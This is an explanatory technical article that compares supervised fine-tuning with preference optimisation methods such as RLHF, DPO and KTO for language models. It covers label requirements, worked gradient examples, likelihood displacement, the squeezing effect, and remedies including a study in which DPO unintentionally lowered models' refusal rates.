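# Preference optimisation and supervised fine-tuning for generative models: what labels they need and whether models learn from errors

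## What are supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, and what labels does each need?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference optimisation are ways to train a generative model further after its main training. SFT raises the probability of example outputs that somebody regards as good. Preference optimisation uses judgements of which of two or more outputs is better, so its training data includes worse outputs as well as better ones. Developers of large language models commonly use both, with SFT first.

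A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, sound or other data resembling its training data. Language models are the easiest kind to follow. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and starts again. The same arithmetic assigns a probability to a text that already exists. For an input $x$ (usually a prompt) and an output $y$ of $T$ tokens, that probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each computed from everything before it:

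$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $\theta$ is its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Any whole paragraph has a tiny probability because so many other paragraphs are possible. The important things are whether training raises or lowers this probability and how it compares with the probability of another output.

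Pretraining sets a model's parameters to make a very large body of text as probable as possible. The resulting base model can continue almost any document, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that, for GPT-3 and similar models, continuing a web page is a different task from following an instruction. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people might believe. Nobody wants a model to assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained parameters on far less data, which developers select for the behaviour they want.

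### Training on demonstrations

The unit of SFT data is a demonstration, an input with one output to imitate. The loss, which is the quantity that training pushes down, is the average negative log-probability of the demonstrated outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the dataset $D$. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so each token of the demonstration adds its own penalty, which is large when the model gave that token a low probability. Pretraining uses the same objective on different data.

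An SFT dataset has no outputs labelled as wrong. Outputs outside the dataset lose probability only because probabilities must sum to one, and the loss contains no information about which should lose most. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and described two problems with likelihood training. It doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and picking a different synonym, and it pulls the model towards any poor demonstrations in the dataset. Ouyang and colleagues also saw a mismatch between likelihood and quality. Their SFT models' loss on held-out examples stopped improving after one pass through the demonstrations, but they trained for 16 passes because the extra passes still raised people's ratings of the outputs.

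### From comparisons to a score

A preference pair consists of an input and two outputs, one of which an annotator has marked as better. The better one is the chosen output, $y_w$, and the worse one the rejected output, $y_l$ (the letters stand for winner and loser). A method that learns from such pairs needs some account of how the judgements arise. The usual one goes back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model every output has a hidden score $r$, and the chance that a person prefers one output to another depends only on the difference of the two scores:

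$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these chances, so comparisons on one input can't show how good an output is in absolute terms.

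The formula is idealised because the chance of a mistake falls towards zero as the gap in quality grows, whereas real annotators sometimes get easy cases wrong too. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.

The older route from pairs to a better model runs through a reward model, a network that takes an input and an output and returns a score. Developers usually build it from the SFT model by fitting a last layer that yields a single number. They then minimise

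$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

over the pairs, where $\phi$ denotes the reward model's parameters. That amounts to making the recorded choices as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. Reinforcement learning follows. The language model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

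Maximising the score and nothing else tends to end badly, because a reward model is reliable only on outputs that resemble the ones in its training pairs. The objective therefore includes a penalty for leaving the neighbourhood of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the language model, usually as it stood after SFT:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

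KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's own outputs. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues include the term to keep the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

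### Doing without the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same optimum with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Its derivation begins with the penalised objective. For any reward function $r$, that objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

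In words, the best model takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output, there to make the new probabilities add up to one. With so many possible outputs it is hopelessly expensive to compute. Taking logarithms and rearranging, however, gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

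The troublesome last term depends on the input alone, so it is the same for both members of a preference pair. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their scores, and in the difference the term cancels. The chance of the annotator's choice now depends on nothing but probabilities that the two language models can compute. Put the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, and write $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the factor by which training has changed an output's probability. Looking for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable then gives the DPO loss, an average over the pairs in the dataset $D$:

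$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Each of the two terms inside is an implicit reward, a score that comes only from how the probability of an output has changed relative to the reference model. The score is positive if the output has become more probable and negative if it has become less probable.

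The smaller β is, the further training can move the model from its reference. At the start the two models are identical, both implicit rewards are zero, and the formula gives every pair a 50% chance of going the way the annotator chose. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the chosen output and halves that of the rejected one. With β at 1, the predicted chance rises to 80%. With β at 0.1, it rises only to about 53%, and to reach 80% the ratio of their probabilities would have to change about a millionfold instead of fourfold. The loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards, so it can fall even while the chosen output becomes less probable.

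In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if the Bradley-Terry model describes the judgements. In practice, their results can differ. When Rafailov and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at the same divergence from the reference model, although both methods had the same objective.

The two methods also train on different outputs. PPO is on-policy because it trains on text that the current model has just generated. DPO in its basic form trains on a fixed set of pairs and samples nothing new, so Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, class it as off-policy. The pairs may come from a quite different model or from the SFT model that DPO starts from. In the second case, they begin on-policy but become increasingly off-policy as the model changes. Rafailov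 and colleagues say that pairs should ideally be sampled from the reference model, but they reused existing datasets for their larger experiments, and an unknown language model had written both answers in the dialogue data.

### What annotators do

Writing a demonstration requires someone who can do the task. For InstructGPT, the set of models that Ouyang and colleagues built from GPT-3, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors using a screening test. Their demonstrations went into a supervised fine-tuning dataset of about 13,000 prompts. For the reward model, the contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs per prompt, across about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairwise labels, but the pairs overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together as if they were separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data.

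Choosing between two outputs takes less work than producing one. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game. They marked one as better, called it a tie or said that they could not tell, which took three to five seconds on average. Most people can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip, even though few could steer a jointed robot through one. Rafailov and colleagues write that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, agree that they may be, but add that comparisons potentially give less direct supervision. The annotator can only choose between the outputs shown, so if both are poor, a correct label still marks a poor output as the preferred one.

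Annotators also do not always agree. The people who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 73% of the time, as did the researchers in the summarisation project, so a different judge would have reversed roughly one comparison in four.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, did away with the pair. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) takes its name from the two psychologists whose account of how people weigh gains and losses inspired the loss. Its data consist of an input, one output and a mark, desirable or undesirable. A thumbs-up button on a chatbot gathers data of just this kind. An output with the undesirable mark is a negative example, something for training to make less likely, and it needs no better partner. The loss starts from the same log-ratio as DPO, here without the β:

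$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

KTO compares this log-ratio, $r_\theta$, with a shared reference point $z_0$, whereas DPO would compare it with the log-ratio of the rejected output. The reference point estimates how far the model as a whole has drifted from the reference model. Training raises $\sigma(\beta(r_\theta - z_0))$ for desirable outputs and $\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta))$ for undesirable ones. Two adjustable weights compensate when one label greatly outnumbers the other.

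Any preference dataset of $n$ pairs can be converted to this format by marking every chosen output as good and every rejected output as bad, which gives $2n$ examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this assumption naive. They also tested whether KTO still benefited from the pairing in the converted data. They kept only one output per prompt from OpenAssistant, a public collection of rated conversations, which cut the data by 72%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting 7-billion-parameter model still beat the one trained with DPO on intact pairs.

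The annotator can be a program. For film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues used a sentiment classifier to determine which of two texts was more positive.

### How the usual order came about

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to train agents on tasks whose goal is hard to write as a formula. They fitted a reward model to human comparisons while the agent was learning, and people had to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of one person's time was enough to teach an agent new behaviours such as a backflip.

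Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to summaries, starting from an SFT model and collecting 64,832 comparisons. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to those by Reddit users 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT-only model ten times as large. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, which explained some of their advantage, and correcting for length lowered their scores by about 5%. InstructGPT then applied the method to many kinds of instructions. Annotators preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. SFT alone improved on GPT-3, and training against the reward model improved on SFT.

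DPO followed in 2023 and removed the most fragile part, the reinforcement learning loop. Many developers now use both DPO and reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open family of language models, most of them trained with the Allen Institute for AI's standard sequence of SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In that last stage, a fixed rule that checks the answer replaces the learned reward model, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains for the preceding generation of Olmo models. *Olmo 3* reports gains at each stage for the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think.

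This sequence is common but not universal. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the developers of Apertus 1.5, another open model, put reinforcement learning between SFT and DPO and finished with a further alignment stage. The Olmo 3 family itself includes "RL-Zero" models, which are trained without SFT. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO worked without SFT on models with 13 and 30 billion parameters, while DPO models trained without SFT tended to ramble.

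Raghavendra and colleagues offer a reason why SFT usually comes first. Their base model often answered school maths problems with a bare word or phrase. Training on ten thousand preference pairs encouraged some step-by-step working but did not reliably produce the required format, and accuracy barely changed. Using a tenth of the same data budget for demonstrations fixed the problem. They argue that because DPO penalises departure from the reference model, a reference model that never writes out its working is a poor starting point.

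### Two claims and a fair test

People make two broader claims for preference optimisation. The first is that, if picking the better output is easier than writing a good one, preference training should depend less on costly, high-quality examples. The second is that contrasting good outputs with bad ones teaches a model something it would not learn from good outputs alone. Ettinger and colleagues make this second claim about Olmo 3 Think, crediting contrastive data with extending the model's reasoning beyond the limits of SFT. Testing the first claim requires experiments that vary the price and quality of labels, while testing the second requires a control, which the well-known early results lack.

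In the summarisation example, the SFT models imitated summaries that Reddit users had written. The models trained on feedback started from these SFT models and then received tens of thousands of further judgements, many of them on summaries better than the originals. Their improvement could come from more data, better data, or the contrast between good and bad summaries. Simply comparing a model before and after DPO cannot separate these explanations either, because the preference dataset adds new chosen outputs as well as rejected ones.

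The SFT-on-chosen baseline distinguishes between these explanations. It is ordinary SFT on only the chosen outputs in the preference dataset, with the same starting model and prompts as DPO. If DPO still performs better, the chosen outputs cannot explain the difference, because both models trained on them.

Rafailov and colleagues included this baseline under the name Preferred-FT. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones, and preferred DPO's about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. Preferred-FT did not improve significantly on the SFT model it started from. This is evidence that contrast helps, but it comes from one task and a model of about 6 billion parameters. Ethayarajh and colleagues also drew their SFT targets from the chosen outputs, and found that the preference stage added virtually nothing to SFT for models of up to 7 billion parameters. They expected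 larger gains with stronger base models, or with SFT data less similar to the preference data.

SFT on chosen outputs already benefits from the comparison used to select them, so using it as the baseline isolates the contribution of the rejected text, not that of the judgement. DPO also adds a reference model, uses a different loss and needs its own learning rate, so a badly tuned baseline can lose for reasons unrelated to errors. For on-policy methods, which generate and score new outputs throughout training, a fixed set of chosen outputs is the wrong control. A fair baseline for these methods is SFT on the best-scoring new outputs, updated as the model changes.

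## How does a rejected example change the model, and when does it do harm?

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps. Each step goes against the gradient, which records how the loss would respond to a small change in every parameter, so comparing the gradients of SFT and DPO shows exactly what a rejected output adds. Take a preference pair and suppose that SFT uses only its chosen output $y_w$. The SFT gradient is

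$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

A step against it raises the log-probability of $y_w$ as fast as possible. DPO uses the whole pair, and Rafailov and colleagues derive its gradient as

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

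where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected outputs. Inside the square bracket, the term for $y_w$ is the same upward push as in SFT. The term for $y_l$ is a downward push on the rejected output, with the same weight.

The factor $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$ sets the size of the step. It is the probability, according to the implicit rewards, that the annotator would have preferred the rejected response, and it starts at 0.5. Once the predicted probability of the annotator's actual choice reaches 95%, the factor is down to 0.05 and the pair barely affects training. In SFT, the gradient from each token shrinks instead as the model's predicted probability for that token approaches 1.

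DPO's factor measures improvement over the reference model, so it can shrink before the model makes the chosen output more probable than the rejected one. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* calls this "premature satisfaction". Suppose the reference model makes the rejected output 100 times as probable as the chosen one, and training cuts the ratio to 10. With β at 1, the factor has already dropped from 0.5 to 0.09, although the model would still write the rejected output ten times as often as the chosen one. With β at 0.1, the factor has only dropped to 0.44, so training continues at almost its initial strength.

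### A model with three outputs

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a model that can produce only three outputs, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each output has a raw score, called a logit, which training adjusts directly. The model converts the logits to probabilities using softmax, which exponentiates each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results.

Suppose a model gives outputs A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An SFT step of size 1 on A raises A's logit by 0.5, which is one minus A's probability, and lowers the logits of B and C by their probabilities, 0.3 and 0.2. If β is 1 and the model still equals its reference, a DPO step of the same size that prefers A to B raises A's logit by 0.5, lowers B's by 0.5 and does not change C's.

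| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After SFT on A | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| After DPO, A over B | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

In this small model, A gains the same amount of probability under SFT and DPO, and both B and C lose some. SFT leaves B more likely than C, as it was before, while DPO makes B less likely than C because the rejected example adds the information that B is the output to avoid.

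The DPO step left C's logit unchanged because pushing A up lowers it in proportion to C's probability, and pushing B down raises it by the same amount.

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, argue that the two pushes are not really equal. They treat $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$, the factors by which training has changed the probabilities of the chosen and rejected outputs, as quantities that training could adjust directly. The loss is then less sensitive to the chosen output than to the rejected one, by the ratio

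$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \rho_w}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \rho_l}\right| = \frac{\rho_l}{\rho_w}$$

Feng and colleagues compare how sensitive the DPO loss is to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected outputs, each measured relative to its starting value. The ratio of the chosen output's sensitivity to the rejected one's is 1 at the start and falls to a quarter once the chosen output has doubled in probability and the rejected one has halved. They conclude that DPO lowers the probability of rejected outputs faster than it raises that of chosen ones, so a model learns what to avoid more readily than what to write. They also expect the result to depend heavily on the SFT model. For example, if the rejected output is already very improbable, most of the gradient goes into making it even less probable.

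This analysis is purely theoretical, and the asymmetry depends on the unit of measurement. The loss is equally sensitive to the log-probabilities of both outputs. In the three-output model, the chosen output A changes more in absolute terms, gaining 0.18 while B loses 0.15, but B changes more in proportion, halving while A grows by 37%. Real training also cannot adjust the two probabilities separately, because both depend on the same parameters, and this matters more than the asymmetry.

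### Shared parameters

A language model has far too many possible outputs to give each its own logit. All outputs share the same parameters, so training on one also changes the probabilities of others. Ren and Sutherland (2024) measured this effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families on 5,000 preference pairs at a time. Every 25 updates, they checked the log-probabilities of many kinds of answer for 500 of the prompts.

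During SFT on the chosen answers, the probability of those answers rose throughout. The probabilities of the rejected answers, paraphrases of the chosen answers and even unrelated English sentences also rose slightly at first. They fell only later, when the direct push had weakened and the requirement that probabilities sum to one outweighed it. The same words in random order became less likely from the beginning. In a real model, SFT on a good answer can therefore temporarily make a similar bad answer more likely, which the three-output model could not show. Ren and Sutherland also found that the chosen answers to other training questions kept becoming more likely. They suggest this as a source of hallucination, since a model may answer one question with material from another.

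During DPO training, the probability of the chosen output often falls along with that of the rejected one. Shared parameters can cause this effect, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. By their definition, it occurs when training reduces the preference loss but leaves the chosen outputs with a lower average log-probability than they had at the start.

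The loss allows the chosen output's probability to fall because it depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards. If the chosen output becomes ten times less probable and the rejected one a hundred times less probable, the loss is the same as if the chosen output's probability had not changed and the rejected one had become ten times less probable. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this problem "likelihood underdetermination", because contrasting two likelihoods doesn't determine their absolute levels. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly traces displacement to the lack of normalisation in the implicit reward. This explains why the loss doesn't prevent a fall, but something else must cause it.

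DPO may lower the probability of chosen outputs because of the model it starts from. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews an argument that this fall is unavoidable. The average of the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the reference model's own outputs is the negative of a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. If earlier SFT has made the reference model's outputs match the distribution of chosen answers, any change to the model's output distribution lowers the chosen answers' average log-probability. Ren and Sutherland's observation that longer SFT makes the later fall worse fits this account. But the argument is strict only when the chosen outputs are a representative sample of the reference model's outputs, and in preference pairs they generally aren't. Razin and colleagues also found displacement in base models that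 had no SFT stage.

### How "No" can turn into "Yes"

Razin and colleagues looked for the cause in the last step of the network. A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden embedding. Every token in the vocabulary has its own list, called its unembedding. A token's logit is the inner product of the two lists, so a change in the hidden embedding moves every token's logit. To raise the preferred token's logit relative to the rejected one's, DPO moves the hidden embedding along the difference between their unembeddings. If the two tokens are similar, most of what they have in common cancels out, and what remains may point towards a token with a quite different meaning.

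A small change to the three-output model reproduces the effect. Let A be "No", B "Never" and C "Yes", with the same probabilities as before, and suppose that training can change only one shared number $s$, which starts at zero. Raising $s$ by 1 leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 3. These values are invented, but DPO does not rule them out. Increasing $s$ widens the gap between "No" and "Never", so a DPO step of size 1 raises $s$ to 0.5. The probabilities become 0.32 for "No", 0.12 for "Never" and 0.57 for "Yes". The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47 because the ratio of "No" to "Never" has grown. But "No" has lost more than a third of its probability, and the opposite answer, "Yes", is now the most likely.

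In general, the log-probability of the chosen output changes at a rate proportional to

$$\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\|^2 - \big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x),\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big\rangle$$

The squared length measures how far pushing the chosen output up raises it, and the inner product measures how far pushing the rejected output down lowers the chosen one. If the inner product is larger than the squared length, the chosen output loses probability. This can't happen when each output has a separate logit, because the squared length minus the inner product is then 1 − P(A) + P(B), which is 0.8 at the start of the example and never negative. Razin and colleagues likewise prove that, in a language model with single-token answers to one prompt, the chosen token never becomes less probable if training leaves the hidden embedding fixed.

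They then tested real models in nearly the simplest setting possible. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After one pass of SFT, they ran 100 DPO steps on a single prompt, with answers such as "No" and "Never".

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
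| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes, and "Yes" after a space |

The values are averages over up to ten runs and record the largest fall at any stage of training, so the fall may have been smaller by the end. Training for a hundred steps on one prompt is also extreme. The result still rules out some simpler explanations, such as conflicts between training examples or a model too small to learn the task.

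The last row of the table shows a huge fall that does no harm, because the probability went to other ways of writing "Yes". Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign, and call it catastrophic when the outputs that gain probability are substantially worse than the chosen one.

### Longer answers and refusals

For outputs of many tokens, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs will cause displacement. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position of the chosen output, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

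$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

A high score means that the model represents the two outputs in a pair similarly. The test used subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, at five levels of the score. In all three models, training on higher-scoring subsets caused larger falls in the probability of the chosen outputs. On the lowest-scoring subsets, the chosen outputs became more probable.

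In *Smaug*, Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues had earlier attributed displacement to pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that few changes would turn one text into the other. Razin and colleagues accept that such pairs can cause displacement in controlled settings, but edit distance did not predict it on UltraFeedback. Whether two responses count as near-identical depends more on how the model represents them internally than on their wording.

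Pairs from different prompts can also interfere with each other. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) first trained on one preference pair and found that answers similar in meaning also became more likely. When it trained on many pairs, their gradients affected related answers elsewhere in the dataset. The paper suggests this "semantic spillover" as another possible cause of displacement.

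The most worrying result comes from Razin and colleagues, who tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests more reliably. They sampled two answers per prompt from each model and labelled refusals as better than compliance. When both answers were refusals or both were compliant, a reward model picked the better one. The models already refused often, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Training with DPO lowered the probability of the rejected refusals, and this made refusals in general less likely. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The drops were similar on held-out test prompts.

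These models were learning only to refuse, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the loss. But most of the dataset consisted of pairs that are dangerous according to the theory. DPO usually improves the model in ordinary instruction tuning, so Razin and colleagues infer that displacement may often be benign there. They expect it to be harmful in mathematics, where few answers are correct and nearly all the probability a correct answer loses goes to wrong ones.

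*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* gives another reason why DPO can help despite displacement, which is that the fall in probability is concentrated on outlier tokens. A token whose probability drops from 1% to 0.01% lowers an answer's log-probability as much as 44 tokens that each lose a tenth of their probability. An answer's total log-probability may therefore fall a lot while the probabilities of most of its tokens barely change.

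### Supporting the chosen output, or removing the pair

The most direct remedy is to add an SFT term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The constant λ sets the strength of the extra term. Razin and colleagues show that this term adds $\lambda\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\|^2$ to the rate at which the log-probability of the chosen output changes. The addition is never negative, but it may be too small to offset the decrease caused by the rejected output. In the "No" and "Never" example, setting λ to 1 means the probability of "No" falls to 0.45 instead of 0.32.

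Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, or DPOP, which intervenes only when something has gone wrong. For each pair it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log\rho_w - \log\rho_l - \lambda\max(0,\,-\log\rho_w)\big]\Big)$$

When the chosen output is at least as probable as it was under the reference model, $\log\rho_w$ is not negative, so the penalty is zero and the loss is plain DPO. Below that level, the upward push on the chosen output becomes $1+\lambda$ times as strong as the downward push on the rejected one. Pal and colleagues report that DPOP outperformed DPO on a wide variety of datasets and tasks, including datasets whose pairs differ a lot in wording. They expected displacement to be a smaller problem on those datasets, so the penalty may also help for other reasons.

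Filtering out the pairs that cause the drop in refusals prevents it. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, and DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT term while training on the full dataset also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but with more than that the drop returned.

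Discarding at least 85% of the labels is expensive when labels cost money. It makes sense for refusals, because comparing two refusals teaches a model little about whether to refuse. But when two proofs differ only in one wrong step, that step may be exactly what the model needs to learn. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) accepts that similar pairs can cause displacement under a DPO-style loss, but argues that they may still hold useful local information. It uses them as comparison signals about an underlying objective instead of optimising their margin directly.

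*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback to compare two existing remedies, DPOP and DPO plus an SFT term, with its own method, MixDPO. MixDPO follows a curriculum and keeps the difficult pairs that other methods filter out. It consistently beat both alternatives, so there are evidently other ways to handle difficult pairs than supporting the chosen output, and one of them worked better on this dataset.

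Another approach replaces the KL divergence in DPO's underlying objective with other measures, which lead to different losses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) derives one called SquaredPO and compares it with DPO on Reddit summaries, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It reports less displacement and more resistance to over-optimisation, the decline in quality that can occur when a model is trained too far on a proxy for quality. On standard benchmarks, it claims only that SquaredPO is competitive. Developers can evidently reduce displacement in several ways, but a smaller fall in the chosen output's probability doesn't guarantee better writing. In all of these tests, researchers compared their own method with someone else's, so a neutral trial would carry more weight.

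### The squeezing effect

When both outputs in a pair lose probability, some other output must gain it. To explain which one, Ren and Sutherland start with a downward push without a matching upward push. In the original three-output model, suppose one step of size 1 lowers the log-probability of C, the least likely output. The step subtracts 0.8 from C's logit and adds 0.5 to A's and 0.3 to B's, because the other logits rise in proportion to their outputs' current probabilities. The new probabilities are 0.62 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.07 for C. C has lost 0.13, and nearly all of it has gone to A.

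The effect is stronger when one output already dominates. If the probabilities start at 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the same step on C changes them to 0.96, 0.04 and 0.003. B loses half its probability even though the training example did not involve B. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that, in simple softmax classifiers, lowering one output's probability this way always raises that of the most likely other output. Squeezing is worst when the model's distribution has a sharp peak and the rejected output was already improbable.

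Pretrained language models have sharply peaked distributions, and a rejected answer from another model or a person is often one that the model would hardly ever write. Off-policy DPO therefore combines both risk factors. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, all the answers they tracked became less probable. The chosen answer fell more slowly than its paraphrases and the rejected answer fell faster than its own, so the labels were having the intended effect on the margin between the two. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most likely next token at each position in each chosen answer. Over eight passes through the data, the log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63. The chosen answers had risen less during SFT, from −130 to −90, even though SFT trains the model directly to make them more probable.

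So DPO had greatly increased the probability of the model's own top predictions, which no annotator had endorsed. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may explain why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after long preference training.

Razin and colleagues dispute that squeezing explains displacement. A preference pair also pushes the chosen output up, and in the three-output model that push exactly cancelled the side effects of pushing B down. They also prove that DPO cannot lower the chosen output's probability when the hidden embedding is fixed, which is the simple setting where Ren and Sutherland derived squeezing. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effects are more complicated when both pushes act on long texts, and say that their conclusions agree well with those of Razin and colleagues. One reason the cancellation can fail is that it needs both pushes to act at the same point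 in the text, but after two answers diverge, the model predicts their remaining tokens from different contexts.

Displacement is the observed fall in the chosen output's probability, and squeezing is one mechanism that moves probability to the model's most probable output, though some later papers, among them *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), treat the terms as synonyms. They also differ in which pairs are dangerous. Squeezing is worst when the rejected output has a low probability under the model, whereas the CHES score flags pairs that the model represents similarly. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the models themselves generated the refusals and the damage was still severe, so on-policy sampling does not fully protect against it.

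Ren and Sutherland weakened the squeezing by running SFT on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones before DPO, so that the rejected answers were no longer improbable when DPO began to push them down. They compared this model with one given the usual SFT and identical DPO training. Before DPO, the model trained on both kinds of answer was slightly worse, winning 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. After six passes, its win rates had fallen to 67% and 54%. Both judges favoured it after DPO, but they differed widely on how often it won.

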